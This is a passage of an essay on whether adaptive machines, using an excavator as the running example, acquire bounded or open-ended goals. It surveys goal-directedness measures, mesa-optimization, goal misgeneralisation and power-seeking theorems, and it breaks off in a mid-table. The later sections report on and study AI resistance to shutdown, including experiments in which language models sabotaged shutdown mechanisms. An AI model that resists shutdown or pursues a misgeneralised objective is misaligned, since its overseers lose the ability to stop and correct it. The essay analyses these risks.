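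The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't imply that a general agent must reach this grade. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes lasting shutdown because a machine that is off can't turn itself back on. A general agent may still learn about shutdown in other ways. For example, a planner built on a large language model was presumably trained on many descriptions of people switching off robots. An excavator with such a planner may represent its own shutdown even though neither the trench nor the digging policy requires it to. This doesn't settle whether the excavator would try to prevent shutdown as a means to its other goals.

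The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gives a moral reason to avoid richer self-models. In 2021 he called for a ban, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so, because conscious systems might suffer. On his account, a system can suffer if it is conscious, has states that are bad for it, and has a conscious self-model that it can't recognise as a model. It then experiences the bad states as its own and can't distance itself from them. Since software is easy to copy, one mistake could cause suffering in a huge number of systems.

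Metzinger's argument depends on consciousness, for which there is no agreed test in machines. A stored arm length or a simulation of six legs falls far short of his conditions, even though Koos and colleagues cite him among the sources for their definition of a self-model. A machine with only a small digging policy loses nothing by following his precaution, because digging doesn't require the kind of self-model that worries him. The precaution is harder to follow with a general planner. Engineers don't write its self-model by hand, so they can't simply leave it out, and they may not know how much of one it has.

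## Set points, bounded tasks and open-ended goals

An excavator with no model of its own shutdown can still seem to want something. The depth rule lowers the bucket quickly while the trench is shallow and slowly once it is nearly deep enough, so people on site will say that the machine is trying to reach two metres. Two metres is a set point, a value that a controller reaches or holds. Whether a set point counts as a goal depends on what having a goal requires.

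### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines purpose in a way that suits controllers well. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition. A clock does not, because its orderly movement has no final condition, and neither does a gun, because it fires just as well at random. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

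The torpedo has negative feedback: it uses signals from the target to reduce its remaining error. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour needs such signals at some point. They also distinguished predictive from non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba moves towards the current position of a source, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be.

On this account, a recorded digging stroke is like the gun. The operator has a purpose for it, but the motion doesn't depend on the depth of the trench. The depth rule is purposeful but involves no prediction.

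Very simple devices meet this definition. *The Things We Do* describes the water clock of the ancient engineer Ktesibios, which kept the water in a vessel at a constant level, much as a toilet cistern does. By this definition, a cistern has a purpose in the same sense as a torpedo. Using the word this way is harmless as long as nobody concludes that such a machine will also defend its purpose.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate system without tacitly relying on human purposes. An excavator's work reliably leaves a trench, a heap of soil and less fuel in the tank, and we call the trench the goal because it is the result we wanted. Taylor preferred to explain purpose through belief and desire, in a sense broad enough that a man can believe his chair will hold him without having thought about it. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and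 Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the original paper.

Feedback partly answers Taylor. An engineer can disturb each result and see which ones the machine corrects. If loose soil slides back into the trench, the depth rule sends the bucket down again. If someone flattens the heap, the machine doesn't rebuild it. So depth has a special role in the machine's behaviour, whatever people want. The test identifies what the machine controls, which is usually what a person standing nearby needs to know, but it doesn't reveal a desire.

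### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked instead what an observer gains by talking about goals. An observer who takes the "intentional stance" towards something predicts its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett's test is whether this is the most efficient way to predict the system successfully. A good chess computer passes, because an opponent does better to assume that it will play strong moves than to trace its circuits. The test doesn't require deciding whether the computer "really" wants to win.

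People can take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. In Bennett's example from *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, this means saying that the thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it at 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve this. Bennett suggests a further requirement for attributing goals, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different stimuli, and a physiologist would find nothing common to these behaviours alone. The goal of getting food unites them. A thermostat has only one way to warm a room, so a description of its mechanism covers everything it does.

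The depth rule fails the unity condition for the same reason. A planner whose job is to finish the trench might meet that condition. It could call the digging policy, request a second machine, or message the site manager about a truck parked in the way. These actions have little in common except that each helps to finish the trench.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends treating agency in AI systems as a matter of degree instead of arguing about whether they will "be agents". Several researchers have tried to measure that degree.

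### Measuring goal-directedness

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the stance into a calculation. An observer watches something move around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and compares two kinds of explanation, that it is a device or that it is an agent. A device follows a fixed rule that gives its next move from its last move and the cell in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. The observer starts by giving each kind a probability of one half, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities as it moves.

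When the system went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than a hundred million times as probable as the agent explanation. A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because a system without that goal would have been very unlikely to find the balloon. One that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, although a person might say that it wanted to avoid walls.

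These verdicts depend on which explanations the observer considers. The only goals considered were the four balloons, so the observer might have rated the wall-follower more likely to be an agent if "stay near the walls" had been a fifth. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

They place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because the mechanical description "if it is cold, start heating" is about as short as the goal description "keep the temperature near the command". The depth rule is a similar case. The policy network in AlphaGo, which can play well without searching ahead, is at the other extreme. Its mechanical description is an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. The boulder policy of Grütter and colleagues resembles this network, since "it is trying to lift the rock" predicts much of what it does. A machine can therefore be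 strongly goal-directed by this standard even if it has frozen weights, almost no memory, and a goal that ends when the rock is in the air.

A scale based on a machine's internal workings might rate the same policy very differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale of purpose on which a system at level 0 only reacts and has no representation of a goal. A system at level 1 can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and one at level 2 keeps its goal within a single context or over a short period. The boulder policy would probably be at level 0.

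MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, and allows for its level of skill, predicts the correct move with probability 0.8. An observer who assumes nothing gives each move 0.5. The score is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability:

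0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score adds up over decisions, so a very simple machine can score highly if it makes enough of them. For example, a controller that chose correctly between "up" and "down" twenty times would score about 13.9.

In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score for the intended goal fell when they enlarged the target area. More kinds of behaviour can reach a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. Likewise, finishing a trench to within five centimetres would be better evidence of a goal than finishing it to within fifty.

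### Why watching the job isn't enough

One of their theorems makes it harder to confirm that a machine's goal is bounded. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. Suppose an excavator can keep a site dry only by digging a trench. An observer who measures its behaviour will find it at least as directed towards the trench as towards dryness, even if its software scores only dryness. The observer can distinguish the two goals only when one outcome occurs without the other, for example when the trench is finished and the site still floods.

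*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a related problem, that behaviour may not reveal how specific a goal is. A mouse that goes after a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry. On a building site, a robot with the goal "dig this trench" would behave the same as one with the goal "dig this trench, then as many others as possible" until the first trench was done.

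They also object that if a maze contains no cheese, wandering at random looks the same as searching for it. The mouse's score for cheese is then zero, which is also the highest score any mouse could get in that maze. They describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that helps here because it estimates what a system can do, then how much of that ability it uses. An excavator that barely scratches hard rock might then count as fully committed to digging the trench.

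Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, which seems too strong. An observer has to choose which goals to test, but how well each chosen goal predicts the behaviour is a matter of fact. The granularity objection still restricts what the tests can show, because ordinary work does not test details such as the limits on a goal.

Some researchers therefore look inside the system. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) count a policy as goal-directed if it is close to the best policy for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers to recognise this property from a network's internal activity.

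Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined the two approaches. They argue against relying on behaviour because a system may fail from lack of ability rather than lack of the goal, and one with an undesirable goal may behave well while that is useful to it. They had a language model with about 20 billion weights find its way across a grid, and trained probes, which are small networks that extract information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and its target, as well as plans several moves long.

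In one version of the task, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves went towards it. Similarly, a robot's planner might fetch a pump for a dry trench because pumps and trenches often appear together in its training data. This misplaced habit would not show that the planner had a lasting goal of collecting pumps.

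*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a causal definition of an agent proposed by Kenton and colleagues. Informally, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if it were aware that its decisions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose a mechanic connects the excavator's hoses backwards, so that a command to lower the bucket raises it. The depth rule keeps commanding a descent, and the bucket rises until it hits its stop. A controller that estimates *b*, like the earlier one, can correct for this. If the true value of *b* is now −0.5, the controller's estimate goes from 1 to 0.25 and then to −0.125, and it reverses its commands. The next movement is four times too large, but after that the controller settles on its target.

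So on this definition, adaptation does make a machine more of an agent, even though its target stays where the engineer put it.

### Tendencies and maximisers

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that "goal-directed" can mean two very different things. A system may tend to bring about some outcome in a range of circumstances, or it may maximise utility, always doing whatever scores best on one fixed ranking of outcomes, given its beliefs. A maximiser takes every worthwhile opportunity to advance its outcome, however unusual, while a system with only a tendency may take few of them.

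Grace describes a spectrum that runs from a thermostat to a full maximiser. After the basic thermostat comes one with a better algorithm, then one that also controls the windows. Much further along is a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. No physical system can reach the far end, because full maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation. Grace calls everything short of it a pseudo-agent, including people.

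Grace imagines a machine, near the thermostat end of the spectrum, that tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy reliably without ever looking for new ways to make a house tidy. It also wouldn't tend to turn itself into a more consistent maximiser, unless some of its reflexes happened to lead there.

If the excavator's hydraulic pump failed with the trench at 1.4 metres, a machine with a tendency to dig would stop, because none of its responses to sensor readings involve trying another way to finish the trench. A maximiser would consider any action that might get the trench finished, including taking over another machine, and might also have a reason to stay switched on.

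A digging policy can be a weak pseudo-agent even though its training maximised a reward, because on site it only turns sensor readings into commands. Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning produced systems closer to a machine made of reflexes than to a maximiser. That still seems right for a digging policy, but less so for a planner, which searches for ways to complete a task.

### Five questions about a goal

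Grace notes that even a true maximiser need not want control of everything, since its goal might be easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. What a goal permits therefore matters as well as how consistently a machine pursues it. A bounded goal is one that someone sets from outside, with limits on its extent, its duration and the effort spent on it. Five questions help to determine whether a goal is bounded:

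1. How much of the result is enough?
2. How far may the result, and the actions taken to get it, reach?
3. How long does the goal last?
4. How much effort may the machine spend?
5. Who sets the goal?

| Goal | How much | How far | How long | At what effort | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About 20 degrees | One house | Until someone changes it | The boiler's output | The householder |
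| "Dig this trench" | Two metres deep | Between two stakes | Until it is dug | Not stated | The site manager |
| "Keep the site drained" | No standing water | The site, but water comes from outside | No end | Not stated | The site manager |
| "Maximise tonnes moved" | Never enough | Not stated | Not stated | Everything available | The owner |
| Curiosity-driven learner | Never enough | Anything it can affect | As long as it runs | Everything available | Designers set the reward, the learner picks targets |

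A thermostat's goal has no end date, but nobody worries about it because the thermostat can only work one switch. Limits on what a machine does can therefore come from its hardware as well as its goal. If an engineer gives the machine more tools, the hardware limit can disappear even though the goal stays the same.

For the task "Dig this trench", four of the questions have clear answers, but the site manager hasn't said how much effort to spend. This omission rarely matters with a digging policy, but a planner with web access and a purchasing account could do much more in response to the same instruction.

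"Keep the site drained" is a maintenance goal, so the machine can never finish it, even though it sounds just as modest. It also shows why the second question has two parts. The ground to be kept dry is within the site, but next winter's water will come from the road and the neighbouring fields, and a sufficiently capable machine could serve the goal by digging up either. The manager would therefore have to limit where the machine may act as well as where the ground has to be dry.

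The instruction "maximise tonnes moved" can never be completed, and every extra hour, litre of fuel and machine helps raise the total. It doesn't require useful work, since moving the same heap back and forth would raise the total indefinitely.

### Two senses of "open-ended"

A goal can be called open-ended because it has no limit or because a machine set it for itself. "Maximise tonnes moved" is open-ended only in the first sense.

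Researchers who build agents that invent their own goals are interested in this other sense. They want a learner that can find things worth practising in a new environment without its designers listing them. One common design is curiosity, which rewards the learner for errors in its own predictions. The reward is largest where the learner predicts poorly, and it fades as the predictions improve.

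A robot rewarded for finding things it can't predict would make a poor trench digger. If it hit a hard layer at 1.4 metres, digging there would be rewarding only until its network could predict the layer's resistance. Digging somewhere else would then bring more reward, so the robot would leave the trench at 1.4 metres. It might also tip out gravel repeatedly, because the fall of each stone is hard to predict. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after learners that get stuck in front of a screen showing random static.

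A self-set goal can still be limited. Engineers could put the curious excavator in a fenced yard for an hour with a fixed amount of fuel. It would choose what to dig, but it could not dig much.

It isn't always obvious who has set a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect definitions of an agent that differ on this point. Franklin and Graesser define an agent as acting in pursuit of "its own agenda", while Wooldridge defines one as acting to meet its "design objectives". Both definitions fit the curious excavator, because its designers wrote the reward and the machine picks each target. They also fit, in a trivial way, the software of Zhao and colleagues that selects a new digging spot after each scoop. The two systems differ in their range of targets, since that software can only choose a place in one pile of soil, while a curious learner can choose anything within reach that it predicts badly.

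The two senses of "open-ended" raise different safety problems. A machine with an unlimited goal can always use more time and resources. A machine that sets its own goals may choose ones that require little of either, but tests of how it pursued one goal may not predict how it will pursue the next.

### When a finite target prompts unlimited effort

A machine that needs only one trench may not stop when it has one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that limiting the amount isn't enough, using the example of an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it has a million, because it may have miscounted or its sensors may be faulty. If its goal is only to maximize the probability of having reached the target, and using resources has no downside, it should keep checking forever.

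Suppose a correct trench is worth 1 and an incorrect one is worth 0. After digging, the machine assigns a probability of 0.1 to the trench being wrong. Each check, with any correction that follows, divides this probability by ten.

| Checks made | Doubt left | Gain from the latest check | Gain minus a cost of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
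| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | −0.0001 |

If checking carries no penalty, a maximiser never stops, because the gain from each further check shrinks but never reaches zero. With a penalty of 0.001 per check, it stops after two, because a third would gain only 0.0009. The target is equally finite in both cases, so a finite target doesn't determine how much effort the maximiser will put into meeting it. This also weakens Grace's exception for goals that are easy to satisfy, since the probability a maximiser assigns to having satisfied one may never reach 1.

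A small penalty for each check can be enough to make the machine stop. With a penalty of 0.000001, it stops after five checks, only three more than with a penalty a thousand times larger. This depends on each check removing most of the remaining doubt. If the doubt fell slowly, many more small checks would be worthwhile.

What the cost includes matters more than its exact size. If it covers only fuel and machine time, the calculation leaves out the disruption from closing a public road to get a better laser reading. Engineers would have to include every side effect they care about, which is difficult because they can't list them all in advance. They can also choose objectives that don't require full maximisation.

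Bostrom's argument applies only to a system that represents its own uncertainty, can identify further checks, and prefers any reduction in uncertainty, however small, to stopping. The depth rule does none of this. It stops the bucket when the sensor reads two metres, even if the sensor is wrong. A planner is more likely to meet the first two conditions, because it can call for a second survey or send up a drone. Whether it meets the third depends on how it weighs small reductions in uncertainty against stopping. An instruction to check the depth twice and then stop would work only if the planner treats it as part of the goal.

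## The argument that adaptation leads to open-ended goals

A site manager can give an excavator a bounded goal, but the machine's training determines what its software does with that goal. Some researchers think that the training that makes a system adaptable can also give it objectives that nobody chose. They are mostly concerned with AI in general. Applied to heavy machines, the strongest version of their argument has five premises:

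1. Heavy work on changing sites needs adaptation.
2. Training a machine to adapt favours policies that choose actions by their long-run results.
3. Such a policy may acquire an objective other than the one its engineers trained it on.
4. That objective reaches beyond the task.
5. Staying switched on and gaining resources would help a machine achieve most objectives of that kind.

If all five claims are true, an excavator trained to cope with unknown ground might act to stop people from switching it off. The argument uses words like "favours", "may" and "most" to describe what is likely, so a single adaptive machine without open-ended goals can't refute it.

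### The need to adapt

Almost nobody disputes the first premise, since a recorded digging stroke works badly once the soil changes. Mines adapt their sites to suit haul trucks, but preparing the ground for an excavator would mean loosening it first, which is much of the excavator's job. The premise therefore holds for digging, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because the adaptation required may be no more than a well-tuned response to the latest readings. The boulder policy of Grütter and colleagues handled hard and soft soil with frozen weights and almost no memory.

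### Search inside a policy

Reinforcement learning credits early movements for the later rewards they make possible. For example, the boulder policy received its large bonus only at the end of a stroke, once the rock was in the air. This supports the second premise if the premise is about training, which keeps the weights that lead to high total reward. But the argument works only if the policy itself predicts the results of different actions and chooses between them, because otherwise the policy contains no objective that could be the wrong one.

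*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a bottle cap to explain the difference between being the product of a search and doing a search. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it was the cap's designer who searched for a way to do that. Similarly, a neural network can be the product of a search through possible weights and do no searching of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a "mesa-optimizer" if it does search, by comparing possible actions or plans against an objective stored inside it.

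They offer a simple model of when training would produce such a network. It measures search effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. Training has *P* bits to spend, and the machine must cope with *N* situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour. A network that can do *x* bits of search for itself costs *f*(*x*) bits of training, and training divides the rest among the situations. The total effort behind the machine's behaviour in each situation is then

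(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and a network capable of ten bits of search costs 500.

| Situations, *N* | Effort per situation without internal search | Effort per situation with internal search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 |

With ten situations, a network does best if all its training goes into tuning a response to each, but with a hundred, each response would get so little training that a network that works out its own responses does better.

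An excavator can meet endless varieties of soil without belonging in the bottom row, because *N* counts only situations that need completely different behaviour, and most soils don't. One rule, such as dragging the bucket along the surface when torque is high, covers many of them. Hubinger and colleagues accept that *N* is vague and that the model rests on questionable assumptions. They also expect internal search to be less likely when the task is restricted or when training penalises computing time, and more likely when the network has a memory. A policy that has one task, must issue commands quickly and has almost no memory is therefore a poor candidate for internal search.

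However, a narrow task doesn't rule out internal search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards over 250 million moves, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure.

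Bush and colleagues trained simple probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square, whether the network would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes from both ends at once, and replaced a route that turned out not to work. The researchers could steer the network's behaviour by altering the routes inside it.

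This is good evidence that a machine with a single task can plan. But the Sokoban network had a memory and ran three rounds of calculation before every move. Moves in the puzzle can also have bad effects that appear much later. A single scoop rarely has such effects, but the order of scoops might, such as when an excavator digs itself into a corner it can't drive out of. Planning is therefore more likely to arise in a policy that chooses the order of work than in one that fills the bucket.

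Imitation learning fits the premise less well. Zhao and colleagues trained their digging policy to reproduce an operator's joystick commands, so training rewarded matching the operator rather than the amount of soil in the bucket. A defender of the premise could reply that the operator was thinking ahead, and the best way to predict someone who plans may be to plan. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about networks that have to predict people. The reply is weak for a policy trained on 104 scoops, which can do well by associating images with movements, much like the machine built from reflexes that Grace describes. It is much stronger for a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

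Even when training rewards later results, those results may come soon after the action. Zhao and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for the policy that moves the arm between pile and truck. If such a policy issued ten commands a second, a reward one minute away would be 600 steps ahead and count for about a quarter of one per cent as much as an immediate one. Training a policy this way gives it almost no reward for preparing for the next day.

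### Objectives that nobody specified

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the third premise with an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach a door or to reach something red, so the reward doesn't favor either goal. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may go to the objects.

In 2019 this was only a thought experiment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) then demonstrated the effect in simple video games. In one, CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.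 They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for the wrong objective.

In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

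Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions that goal misgeneralisation requires. First, training must be varied enough to give the agent robust abilities, since otherwise it will fail in new conditions. Second, there must be a proxy, which is another objective that correlates with the intended one in training but not afterwards. A good excavator meets the first condition by design. That condition is the best link between adaptation and wrong objectives, because a machine that stalls in unfamiliar clay can't competently pursue any objective there.

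More varied training also helps prevent the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere in the level.

Engineers can only vary a feature deliberately if they know that it matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a proxy can survive ordinary training if the cases that expose it are rare enough. Suppose engineers want an excavator to dig two metres deep and train it on 1,000 simulated sites, 995 of which happen to have a hard layer at exactly that depth. If a policy that digs to the hard layer scores 1 on each of those 995 sites and 0 on the other five, its average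 is 0.995. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could end with this policy. On a site where the layer is four metres down, the machine would then dig twice as deep as it should.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret, the gap between the policy's score and the best possible score. An opposing program keeps choosing the sites where the gap is largest. In the example, it would choose the five unusual sites, where the regret is 1, until the policy learned to dig to two metres. They prove that a policy that is nearly optimal by this standard can't do much harm to the real goal by pursuing the proxy. The proof assumes that engineers can simulate the unusual sites and score them correctly. The guarantee is also weaker for a machine that sees only part of its surroundings.

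In experiments in small grid worlds, training on randomly varied levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based training was more robust but sometimes failed too. Egli also used random variation to prepare an excavator for different soils, so engineers have reason to check whether digging policies learn proxy goals, although nobody has shown that they do.

It isn't always clear what counts as goal misgeneralization. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues require the agent to earn a low reward but never define "low". A trench four metres deep is plainly wrong, but one that is ten centimetres too deep might mean that the robot learned a proxy goal or just that its bucket is worn.

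Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the known examples involve very simple systems, and that wrong generalisations become rarer as systems see more of the world. When asked about hoarding keys, the language model GPT-4o explained why it would be a mistake. But a model that can explain a mistake may still make it, and the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes fetched a key it no longer needed. The objection also gives little reason to expect fewer wrong generalisations from digging policies, which are themselves very simple systems. The third premise is plausible for them, but the objectives they might acquire are modest, such as digging to the hard layer.

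### Reaching beyond the task

A learned objective may have no limit because training did not require one. In CoinRun, reaching the coin ended the level, so the agent never had to learn when to stop. Similarly, if every simulated dig ends at two metres, a digging policy gets no practice at stopping, and on a real site it might keep digging until other software stopped it. Its objective would be open-ended in how much it digs, and this possibility is the best support for the fourth premise.

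Such an objective would still be about digging. To resist shutdown or acquire fuel, the machine would have to respond to things outside the trench, and a system can't pursue something it can neither represent nor act on. Zhao and colleagues' movement policy receives only numbers about the arm and its path. If none of those numbers changes when the site manager comes to switch the machine off, the policy's commands can't change in response. The arm might still hit the manager by accident.

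A network can plan well within a small world without information about anything outside it. The plans that Bush and colleagues found in the Sokoban network, for example, concerned squares, boxes and the player's route.

A defender of the premise could reply that a policy can learn to avoid something without any concept of it. The boulder policy presumably learned to avoid the movements that made the simulator end an attempt, even though none of its inputs described an attempt or its end. If the simulation had included a person who walked up and stopped the machine, and the policy could sense that person, training might have favoured movements that kept the person away.

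This reply is correct, and it means that a machine isn't safe just because it lacks a concept of shutdown. Engineers have to check whether its inputs contain any sign of an approaching stop, whether its outputs can affect that stop, and whether training ever rewarded it for doing so. These checks are quick for a small digging policy but harder for a fleet that trains overnight on the day's recordings. If the score is kilograms per shift, shifts with many stops score badly, and training may gradually favour ways of digging that don't set off the alarms, even if no machine in the fleet has a goal of staying on.

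### Staying on and gaining resources

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that highly intelligent systems would tend to seek power in pursuit of their goals. An excavator can't move rock, drain a site or collect gravel if it is off or out of fuel, so the same intermediate steps, such as staying on and getting fuel, help with quite different goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved part of the idea as a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and an agent that observes its state and follows the best possible policy. The agent's power in a state is roughly the best reward it could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state in which the agent is off forever has a power of 1/2, the average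 of one random number. A state that offers a lasting choice between two outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues prove that an agent tends to do better by keeping more options open, provided that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. This holds for "most" reward functions in the sense that, if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, most of the shuffled versions favour the action that keeps more options open. Their main result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future.

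For example, an excavator might finish parked by the trench, parked at the gate, parked at the fuel tank, or switched off. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. In 18 of them, the highest reward goes to a parked state, which the excavator can reach only by staying on, so staying on is optimal three times in four. Being off has the same average reward as each parked state, but there are three parked states.

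The result changes if the reward depends only on the trench.

| What earns the reward | Best reward if off | Best reward if on | Is it better to stay on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random value for each end state | One random value | The highest of three | Three times in four |
| A finished trench, which is already dug | 1 | 1 | No difference |
| A finished trench, with 60 centimetres still to dig | 0 | 1 | Yes |
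| The same, but another machine will finish it | 1 | 1 | No difference |

The preference for staying on disappears when the trench will be in the same state either way. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which relies on shuffling the rewards as if the four end states were unrelated. But a reward that depends only on the trench gives all four the same value if the trench is finished in all of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward instead of picking one at random.

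The third row is less reassuring because even a robot with a perfectly bounded goal has an incentive to stay switched on while the trench is unfinished and nobody else will finish it. Limiting the goal removes this incentive only once the job is done.

Resources work in a similar way. If the trench takes 100 litres of fuel, any more is useful only as insurance, but an excavator that maximised tonnes moved could use every litre it got. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

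Thorstad challenges the theorem by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, an imaginary network of many harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland offers more options than staying at work, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that were a good guide to real agents, engineers could make them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If real agents would instead see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then counting states is also a poor way to predict what they will do about shutdown.

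This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad also points out that an aim can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things. This reply depends on the agent also caring about other things, and a score based only on kilograms of soil leaves out the values that stop people from robbing banks.

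The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and trained policies are rarely optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward, and treats as an open question whether trained AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close the gap between optimal and trained policies by extending the analysis to agents that have learned a goal from limited training. They assumed that such an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, however strange that function is in other situations.

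In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls this assumption implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if they have never seen an albino snake. Networks also apply what they have learned to similar cases. That seems right for cases that resemble the training, but the CoinRun agent carried over the wrong lesson, so a network that generalises may not generalise as its designers intended.

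A theorem by Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad also reviews, doesn't depend on counting reward functions. It makes six assumptions, one of which is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with its shutdown button, apart from the results. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. A digging machine has this preference while its trench is still too shallow.

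Thorstad replies that a request to shut down also carries information. Suppose finishing the trench is worth 1 to a planner and injuring someone carries a penalty of 1,000. When the site manager orders a stop, the planner raises its estimate of the chance that someone is in the trench from one in a million to one in a hundred. The expected penalty for continuing is now 10, which outweighs the value of finishing, so the planner has good reason to stop. But this works only if the planner's objective penalizes injuries and the planner has a model of why people order stops.

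### Shutdown tests on language models

Researchers can test some of this directly on language models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Partway through a series of maths problems, the models learned that asking for the next one would trigger their shutdown. Some sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on with the problems.

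Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they were not told to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. They report resistance in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

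The models may have been confused about what people wanted. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment in which anything except immediate compliance by Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as a failure.

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
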